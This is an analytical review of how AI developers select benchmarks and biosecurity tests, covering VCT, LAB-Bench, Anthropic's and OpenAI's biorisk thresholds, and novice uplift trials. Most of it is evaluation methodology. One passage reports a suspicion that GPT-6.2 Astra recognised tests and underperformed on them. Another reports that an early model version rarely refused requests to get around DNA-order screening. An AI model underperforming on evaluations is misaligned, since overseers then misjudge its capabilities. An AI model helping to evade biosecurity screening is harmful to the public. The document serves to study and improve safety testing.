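In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied the benchmarks that companies highlight when they launch a model. They recorded by hand all 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

Most of the tests (63.2 per cent) were used by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a set of mathematics competition problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. This makes it hard to compare models from different companies.

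Companies also disagreed about what the same benchmark measured. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes described it as a test of reasoning. xAI first used it as evidence of coding ability and later of "cost-efficient intelligence". If the companies had chosen the benchmark to measure one particular ability, they would probably have agreed on what that ability was.

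Companies kept mentioning a popular benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, after a report of errors in it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the benchmark's text-only biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report, but many of them would have come late in the year anyway because the benchmark was new in 2025.

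Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use these benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" to tell a story of progress. They also point out that companies increasingly promote their models with benchmarks they created themselves. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 were created wholly or partly by a company that used them on its own model.

Marketing is a plausible explanation for this pattern, but companies also sell different kinds of model, and a new ability, such as using software tools, needs a new test. The researchers worked from published announcements, so they did not see any disappointing scores that companies left out.

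Their findings apply only partly to dangerous-capability tests. The researchers excluded model cards, where companies usually put safety results, and none of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety. The study shows how developers select scores when promoting a product. This is a reason to check whether they select scores the same way in their safety reports, but it is not evidence that they do.

### What companies leave out

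*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven topics on which the results might embarrass a company, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the labour of content moderators. It searched for evaluations of these topics in 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and in 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. A report scored 0 on a topic if it contained nothing about it and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation.

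The developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outside evaluations 2.62. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose their sources. A developer's report scored zero for every topic it omitted, while an outside study was included because it had evaluated one of the topics.

Changes in what one company reports over time are better evidence of its priorities. Meta's reports on bias were detailed for its early Llama models but had become vague by Llama 4. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, though Meta still gave full details for Llama 4. Companies had already reported this kind of information, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they later reported less.

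Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that companies are silent about environmental costs because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A third said that toxic output receives more attention because companies worry it would harm their reputation and already know how to treat it as a corporate risk.

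These interviews are the most direct evidence that reputation influences testing, though the sample was small and unrepresentative. The researchers also excluded biosecurity and similar areas from their figures. Many developers have promised in writing to run evaluations in those areas, and some now have legal duties, so people would be more likely to notice if they stopped reporting. Companies may also run evaluations without publishing the results, so sparse reporting does not prove that they did little testing.

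Reputation can also push a developer in either direction. A high score is useful in advertising, but on a dangerous-capability test it may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay the launch. SecureBio warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on such a test while its real abilities continued to grow, but gives no example of one doing so. A frightening result can also make a model look impressive. Baack and colleagues make this point about GPQA Diamond, which its creators intended for research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. A high score on it suggests that a model has outgrown human oversight, which helps make the model seem superhuman.

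A company might prefer easy tests or hard ones, depending on whether it wants its model to look powerful or safe. Reputation can therefore explain almost any choice of tests after the fact, so it is a weak explanation unless someone uses it to predict the choice in advance. For example, someone could predict that developers drop a dangerous-capability test more often after an embarrassing result than after a favorable one. Checking this would require a record of the tests a company ran but did not publish.

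The Ada Lovelace Institute was harsher in 2024, concluding that evaluations seemed to serve "corporate needs or academic curiosity" more than the public or regulators, and that companies could strategically choose which ones to use. Some of its interviewees also said that results did not always change a company's release decisions. The institute was writing before the European code and California's law, and about evaluations of every kind.

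### Scorecards and outside evaluators

Public ratings give developers another reason to care about appearances. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, rates developers on 100 indicators, but Reuel and colleagues point out that it covers risk evaluations only in broad terms, such as whether the developer has demonstrated a model's risks. A company could satisfy such an indicator with a poor test as easily as with a good one. If ratings affect behaviour at all, they may encourage companies to publish more tests but not to choose better ones.

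Outside evaluators could counteract these pressures if they were independent. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checked what readers can learn about evaluators' independence from 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside organisations. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items. The lowest average, 0.15, was for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports gave any of this information, and none gave a full account. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, which all test other organisations' models, scored zero on this item.

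The scores measure disclosure, so a zero means only that a reader can't rule out that money influenced the result. The average for disclosing the evaluators' access and resources was also low, at 0.35. Readers need this information because an evaluator with a week and a restricted version of the model is much more likely to miss something.

Evaluators can depend on a developer for access to its models even if they take no money from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had difficulty getting access to its models. An evaluator that published a damaging report might reasonably fear being refused access next time. A government institute with its own budget has the same problem wherever developers can choose whether to give access.

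By contrast, an organisation that raises money to study a danger has some reason to find the danger serious. The Active Site trial is a counterexample, because its organisers published the result even though it showed less benefit from AI than most of the experts surveyed had expected.

### How far developers' choices overlap

Some of the similarity between companies could come from copying. In their study of launch announcements, Baack and colleagues mention institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who developed the idea in 1983, thought that organisations copy each other most when they are unsure what works. AI developers are good candidates for this kind of copying, because little is known about which tests predict harm. But DiMaggio and Powell also described other causes of similarity,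 including legal pressure and shared professional training, so similarity alone does not show that companies copied each other.

The amount of overlap depends on what one compares.

| What companies might share | Companies compared | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in launch announcements | 11 developers, 2025 | 37% of benchmarks used by more than one developer, 7% by six or more | Baack and colleagues |
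| Dangers covered by safety policies | 12 developers, December 2025 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common | METR's comparison of policies |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | METR and the UK institute both tested models from both companies | Staufer and colleagues |

Companies largely agree about the dangers and sometimes use the same outside evaluators, but the benchmarks in their announcements mostly differ, apart from a small core that many companies share. None of these comparisons measures how much the dangerous-capability tests in the companies' system cards overlap. The Frontier Model Forum gives LAB-Bench and WMDP as examples of suitable benchmarks for developers in general, which suggests some overlap.

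Some developers disclose too little for a useful comparison. Staufer and colleagues gave their lowest average score, 0.22 out of 2, to a 2023 report from Mistral and to DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Neither contained anything about the assumptions behind the evaluations, their limitations or who carried them out. The highest score, 1.44, went to Google's paper on Gemini 1.5, but another Google document from the same month scored only 0.56. The scores measure how thoroughly a company reported its evaluations, so a low score does not mean that the company ran no dangerous-capability tests.

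The launch announcements contain a few hints that companies copy each other's choice of benchmarks. The companies disagree about what LiveCodeBench measures, as one would expect if some of them had adopted it because it was popular and found a use for it afterwards. Benchmark choice also varies by region. GPQA Diamond was the most popular benchmark among Western developers but eighth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench was first in China and sixth in the West. This may be because companies copy their closest rivals, or because they sell to different customers.

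### Other explanations for the overlap

Developers could arrive at similar tests without copying each other because they worry about similar attackers. If most experts name the same bottleneck, several companies will test for it. If this explanation is right, companies with different threat models should choose different tests. Companies' thresholds for biological weapons do differ, so if several report the same question set, they probably didn't derive it from their thresholds.

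Developers may also choose similar tests because they share suppliers. Few organisations have the expertise to write questions about virology or to examine a model for dangerous abilities, so developers that seek outside help will often use the same ones. An evaluator with only a week to work will naturally reuse tests it has already built. Companies could therefore end up with overlapping sets of tests even if none of them had read a rival's system card.

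Cost has a similar effect. Once someone has spent $400,000 on a good set of virology questions, every other developer can save money by using it. Secrecy may narrow the choice further. SecureBio points out that the closer a test comes to a real threat, the stronger the case for keeping its contents private. Developers may therefore share their more general, weaker tests and keep the more realistic ones to themselves, which would make published batteries look more alike than the full ones.

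Regulation is only a partial explanation, because neither the European code nor California's law prescribes a particular test. The code may still indirectly encourage companies to choose similar tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, it refers to "best practice" and "the state of the art" when it defines "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. A company can most easily show that it meets such standards by pointing to what other companies do, and the same reasoning could apply to its choice of tests.

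Finally, developers may want results that people can compare. A regulator can't tell which of two models is more dangerous if each company uses its own questions. Comparisons over time are also useful, and SecureBio explains that researchers can make them even as each benchmark saturates, provided they run the old and new benchmarks on some of the same models. A developer that wanted comparable results would deliberately adopt a rival's test, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from imitation.

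Knowing when each company adopted a test would help to separate these explanations. If developers copy each other, a test should appear in other companies' system cards soon after a prominent company first uses it, even when their threat models differ. If they share a supplier, the test should appear wherever that supplier works. If they are responding to new rules, many companies should change their tests at about the same time. The evidence so far does not include such a history for dangerous-capability tests, and imitation remains less well supported as a motive than cost or reputation.

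### The case for the developers

Much of the case for the developers' approach comes from people outside the companies. SecureBio argues that critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether are asking for better evidence than costs and the pace of releases allow. It compares benchmarks to the laboratory tests that researchers run on a new drug before trials with patients. It considers benchmarks better evidence than theoretical argument and says they can help rule out a danger.

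Righetti agrees that a full trial for every model is infeasible. He adds that a trial can underestimate a model, because the result depends on how well the participants use it. In the Active Site study, 40 per cent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the AI work out what had gone wrong with an experiment. Replacing benchmarks with trials would therefore remove some errors but introduce others.

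This is a good reason to use cheap tests but a weaker reason to rely on them alone, because models now beat the experts on most biology benchmarks. SecureBio also stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do far more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one. By that reasoning, a company that can't afford better evidence should add safeguards. Righetti recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

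The researchers in the studies described here counted what companies published, scored the published reports or asked people about their work afterwards. None of them observed a developer choosing its tests. To establish why a company chose a test, someone would need to know which alternatives it considered, what reasons its staff gave at the time and which results it decided not to publish. The METR team that now has employee-like access at Anthropic may be able to see some of this, but its task is to assess the risks of Anthropic's models, not to study how the company picks its tests.

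## Biology question sets and the decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards against biological weapons that it had not applied to any earlier model, because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons.

Many of those tests were sets of questions. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight developers the following month. Automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of the tests Anthropic reported, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP).

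### What the questions ask

Many of the troubleshooting questions in SecureBio's VCT combine text with an image, and many rely on tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up in practice and rarely write down. The questions were meant to have answers that nobody could find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

FutureHouse built LAB-Bench to test whether AI could be a useful research assistant in biology. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences. Developers use only some parts of it to assess risk. For one part, ProtocolQA, FutureHouse put errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to spot them. Epoch doubts that these artificial errors resemble the mistakes people make in real labs. It also points out that an attacker could look up the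 correct protocol.

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It is meant to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and many of its questions resemble a science quiz. Researchers can use them to check whether a model has forgotten a fact, but they are less useful for measuring risk, because a model can know textbook facts without being able to guide anyone through practical work.

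Epoch considers VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other two, mainly because it focuses on tacit knowledge. By June 2025, models had largely saturated the other two but not VCT. Even so, OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8 per cent on VCT that spring, about twice the experts' average.

Models have since moved further ahead of human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61 per cent for OpenAI's newest flagship model, a similar score for Claude Opus 5.5, and 21.6 per cent for human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on VCT-v2, which SecureBio revised to make shortcuts harder, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score on the original test. The figures leave out questions the model refused to answer.

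Models can still gain 39 percentage points on VCT, so it can show which of two models knows more virology. But leading models have outscored the experts on it since o3, so developers can no longer use it to rule out danger.

### What Anthropic tested in May 2025

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it reached the lower of the company's two CBRN thresholds, the one for helping people with a basic technical background. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers ten kinds of biology test:

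- **Question sets:** virology questions with images, parts of LAB-Bench, and questions about biological weapons.
- **Longer tasks:** extended virology problems, creative biology, short exercises in computational biology, and an attempt to get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders.
- **Tests with people:** an uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon, expert red-teaming for ASL-3, and more expert red-teaming for the next level, ASL-4.

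The LAB-Bench scores followed a trend that Epoch found across biology benchmarks, in which models approached full marks and overtook human experts. Such scores could not rule out danger, and they did not show that a novice could make a weapon with Opus 4.

The uplift trial came closer to answering Anthropic's question, but outsiders could not interpret its threshold. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic had decided that a fivefold improvement would mean significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125 per cent, which, as Epoch observes, makes sense only if scores can go above 100. Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme.

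Anthropic concluded from the tests as a whole that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" because models' knowledge in these fields kept improving. It called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional. It also admitted it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift, and said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

Anthropic's staff based the decision on both scores and expert opinion, and had to judge how much weight to give each. They had not needed to make that judgment for an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, because it had not reached even the company's most cautious thresholds for biological risk.

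### Epoch's review of the tests

Epoch asked whether developers' biology tests gave strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons. It concluded that the tests did not, but still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

Much of Epoch's criticism concerns what developers left out of their reports. Some secrecy is sensible, but developers also omitted details that seem harmless to publish, such as who did the red-teaming and how hard evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities. Readers therefore had to trust the companies, even Anthropic, which published more than any other developer. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3 and o4-mini, and Epoch found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

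The companies' private tests also made it hard to compare their models. Epoch thought o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders couldn't tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. Two equally dangerous models could therefore have received different safeguards because their developers ran different tests.

Epoch also considered two objections from people who doubt that language models add much to the danger. The first is that making a weapon takes physical skill, which people learn by doing experiments and written tests can't measure. Epoch accepts that the tests miss this skill but thinks sceptics may exaggerate its importance, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. It adds that some tacit knowledge isn't physical, so the rise in test scores should still matter to people who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier.

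The other objection is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Existing tests barely cover this obstacle. However, many people already have access to such laboratories, and a model might be more dangerous in their hands than in those of a complete amateur. Epoch says the tests cover enough of the process to make the risk plausible, but it does not claim to have settled either dispute, and it says experiments in real laboratories are probably necessary to learn more.

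### The criticism of the threat models

Some months before Anthropic's decision, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had made the more basic criticism, in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, that the threat models behind biology tests were too weak for the results to mean much, however well evaluators designed the tests.

The usual threat model for chatbots assumes that a language model makes an attack more likely by making dangerous knowledge easier to find and understand. Peppin and colleagues argue that getting information is only an early stage. An attacker must also form the intention, produce a live biological agent, test it and spread it successfully. They knew of no empirical study that connected better access to information through a language model with success at these later stages. The few studies that had compared chatbots with the internet had not shown a statistically significant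 benefit even for information and planning.

They also cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for such work. These estimates don't settle how much an AI model adds to the risk. Sceptics can take them as evidence that the barrier is high, but a model that supplied a missing piece of knowledge to even a small share of those people could matter.

Peppin and colleagues recommend that researchers study the whole sequence from the intention to cause harm to the release of a biological agent. They also recommend paying more attention to models built for biology, such as those that predict protein structures, and less to general-purpose ones. At the time, they considered the specialised models also too limited to be an immediate danger.

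Employees of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, which might benefit from lighter testing requirements, co-wrote the paper with academics and Ada Lovelace Institute staff. The paper's conclusion that language models posed no immediate risk applied to the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

The distinction between general and specialised models has also become less clear. In one of SecureBio's recent tests, an AI agent must rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers about them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent across the tasks, in some cases beating the published results. If a general model can build specialised tools, a policy that covers only those tools would miss some of the risk.

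### Why a doubtful test can still justify caution

Epoch defends the new safeguards by arguing that a company has reason to take precautions if it cannot rule out a very severe harm, even without proof of danger.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that a model really could give dangerous help, *H* the expected damage if it could and had no safeguards, *r* the share of that damage that safeguards would prevent, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having if:

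*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion in expected damage, and safeguards costing $50 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards would pay for themselves if the chance that the model was dangerous were above 1 per cent. If a test raised a developer's estimate of that chance from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the developer should add the safeguards, even though the model would still almost certainly be harmless.

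Peppin and colleagues' objection applies to the numbers in the calculation. If nearly every novice would fail in the laboratory however good the model's advice was, then *H* is much smaller and the case for safeguards is weaker. *C* should also include the restrictions on legitimate biologists. Without a sound threat model, a developer could choose figures that justify almost any restriction, or that justify having no restrictions.

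Precautions also work only if the developer applies them. Anthropic did not run its bioweapon filters on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025, when it introduced the safeguards, and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. Webull, an online broker that publishes company news, reported that Anthropic had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but that the company acknowledged similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

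### What developers run after saturation

Developers have kept some of the old question sets. Anthropic still used VCT in June 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a life-sciences model, lists virology troubleshooting questions and an open-ended version of ProtocolQA among its biology tests.

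SecureBio has added harder sets of questions on human pathogens, molecular biology and highly specialised research. On these, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models in one area and worse in two. It still scored far above the typical human expert on all of SecureBio's question sets, so the harder questions have not restored the experts' lead over models that once reassured developers.

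Other new tests require predictions that a model cannot look up. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result supported a given hypothesis. Leaked answers are unlikely to be a problem, but the sample is very small. If a model predicted 70 per cent of the results correctly, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points in either direction. OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

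In another new test, by Sequitur Research, the model runs a simulated laboratory. It has to plan a genetic modification of harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes, in work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. This covers much more of the process than a question about a protocol. But the simulated facility is advanced and well resourced, so the test leaves out the problem of getting access to one. OpenAI also has no threshold yet for a concerning result.

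OpenAI's and Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests both include a task in which a model predicts how well variants of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, will package their genetic material.

Pre-release testing can also find problems unrelated to how high a model scores. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the separate filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help getting around DNA-order screening, while previous models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio considered this more important than any of its capability results.

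### How Anthropic judges its models now

Anthropic has replaced the threshold it used for Opus 4. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives the current definitions. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

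Anthropic used to say only that it could not rule out help with known weapons. It now judges that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, and treats its other recent leading models as having them too. The disagreement is now about CB-2, where the company's judgments rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Judgment | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Opus 4: ASL-3 risk not ruled out (May 2025) | Test scores, an uplift trial and expert red-teaming |
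| Mythos 5.1: below CB-2 (September 2026) | Mostly expert opinion, with some automated tasks |
| Opus 5 and Opus 5.5: below CB-2 (July and September 2026) | Comparison with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 |

In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, though it thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It called the decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", in a passage reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

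A post on LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision relied mainly on experts who found the model's strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance too weak. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. With so few, replacing one or two could change the result.

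The reviewers also question one of the automated tasks, in which models and people design RNA sequences. People could spend two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and a budget of a million tokens (small units of text), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. A larger budget might raise the model's score.

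Their strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk for this model, although it had let outsiders study other risks. An independent reviewer could have examined the experts' unpublished reasoning, and such a review matters more when a decision depends on opinion.

Anthropic assesses its Opus models by comparing them with other models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 scored slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology, but Anthropic considered it the weaker model because it wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated tasks. Anthropic therefore gave more weight to how the model worked than to its virology score, and released it with the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier Opus model. Mowshowitz asked why Fable, which is close to Opus 5 in ability, then needed stricter biology filters.

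Opus 5.5 did get the stricter filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If the experts were wrong about Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's judgment of Opus 5.5 could be wrong for the same reason.

The August Risk Report assesses risk as well as capability. Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about novel ones. This is compatible with a CB-1 rating, because the risk also depends on safeguards and on how many people attempt an attack. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for an earlier Mythos model, describes the same shift in Anthropic's policy since February 2026, from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's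 decision to consider both the total risk and how much its models add to the risk from other developers' models. He also notes that the threshold definitions have become more detailed.

### The mixed results for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate groups of tests to inform the two levels. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the "High" tests and slightly better on the "Critical" ones. However, it improved greatly in Sequitur's simulated laboratory.

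Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. OpenAI did find more signs that this model could tell when it was being tested. But the tests also measure different things, so a model could get better at running a long experiment without learning more virology. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. This is again expert opinion, and from only two people. Because they were instructed to use short, open-ended prompts like those of an attacker without specialised knowledge, their verdict is weaker evidence about what a skilled biologist could get from the model.

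Mowshowitz doubts that the model should be rated "Critical" in biology but isn't confident. OpenAI has begun to prepare for crossing that threshold and is developing four representative scenarios to improve its threat models and safeguards.

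## Trials with people: large gains on screen, small gains in the laboratory

Unlike question sets, which test a model by itself, uplift trials test the people who use it. Researchers published two uplift trials on biology in February 2026. In one, done on a computer, novices with AI were several times as likely to answer correctly as novices with only the internet. In the other, done in a laboratory, AI made no significant difference to how many novices completed the main tasks. Both trials used models from mid-2025.

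### Biology problems on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets. (LLM stands for large language model, and *in silico* means on a computer.) One group could put the same problem to several AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers. The other could search the internet but not use AI. Both groups had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

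In one part of the trial, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. In the other part, 47 other people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.

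AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an increase by a factor of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of about 0.05, and multiplying these by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent.

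The gains were much larger on some problems than on others. On the virology questions of the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, compared with 22.2 per cent for expert virologists. On questions about human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 per cent, again above the experts' 31.0 per cent. On questions about molecular biology, experts scored 32.5 per cent and novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent. The comparison with experts is rough because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

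AI did not help with a long virology task, on which novices scored 53.4 per cent with it and 58.2 per cent without it. The researchers had given every participant the most important published paper on the subject. They suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, because participants had to understand the right literature rather than find it. The evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it suggests that how much AI helps depends heavily on what the comparison group already has.

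Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Novices with AI beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, but a few participants had found questions from that set online, and the researchers stopped using it early.

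Most of the question-set results depend on only ten people. Some participants, though new to biology, also had experience testing models or writing prompts. Beginners without that experience might get less out of the same models.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a participant who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and an exam question may not look dangerous enough to trigger a refusal.

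### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Before 2026, trials in real laboratories were tiny. In 2025, for example, researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten novices try to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those who used AI did somewhat better, but with so few people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Active Site's trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was far larger, with 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. All participants had four hours of training in using AI beforehand.

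The participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The models ran without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

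The tasks resembled the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the organisers used harmless materials and kept the stages separate. Their main measure, which they had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The table combines figures from Hong and colleagues with figures from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

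| Task | Completed with AI | Completed with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra task) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

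The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. The difference in the table narrowly missed statistical significance, but participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without it, a statistically significant difference. However, leaving out people who stopped attending can unbalance groups that were balanced at the start. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

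Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. A lead at one step tends to carry over to the next, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so the 21 leads are weaker evidence than they appear. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

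Because so few participants finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). AI may therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it. The researchers put the probability that it helped at a typical task at about 86 per cent.

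### What the trial could not detect

The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Based on pilot work, the organisers expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

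Far fewer people finished, so the trial had much less power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success from AI, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. A standard calculation suggests that detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent four times out of five would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

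The main result therefore rules out the very large effect the organisers had planned for, but not a doubling. The pooled analysis narrows the range of plausible effects, but only for success at a typical task, not at a whole project.

If accuracy without AI was 5 per cent, Zhang and colleagues' interval, converted from odds into a ratio of percentages, runs from about 2.4 to 5.3. Hong and colleagues' interval for a typical task runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The intervals barely overlap, so AI probably helped more on the computer than in the laboratory. But the trials also used different people and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

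An average can also hide a few very capable people. In the internet group, about 14 participants assembled the DNA and about nine produced the virus. If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, one or two people would have managed both, but five did. Success was apparently concentrated among people who were unusually able or persistent, as a serious attacker might be. Only nine people across both groups managed both tasks, which is too few to show whether AI helped such people more than it helped the rest.

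### What the experts expected

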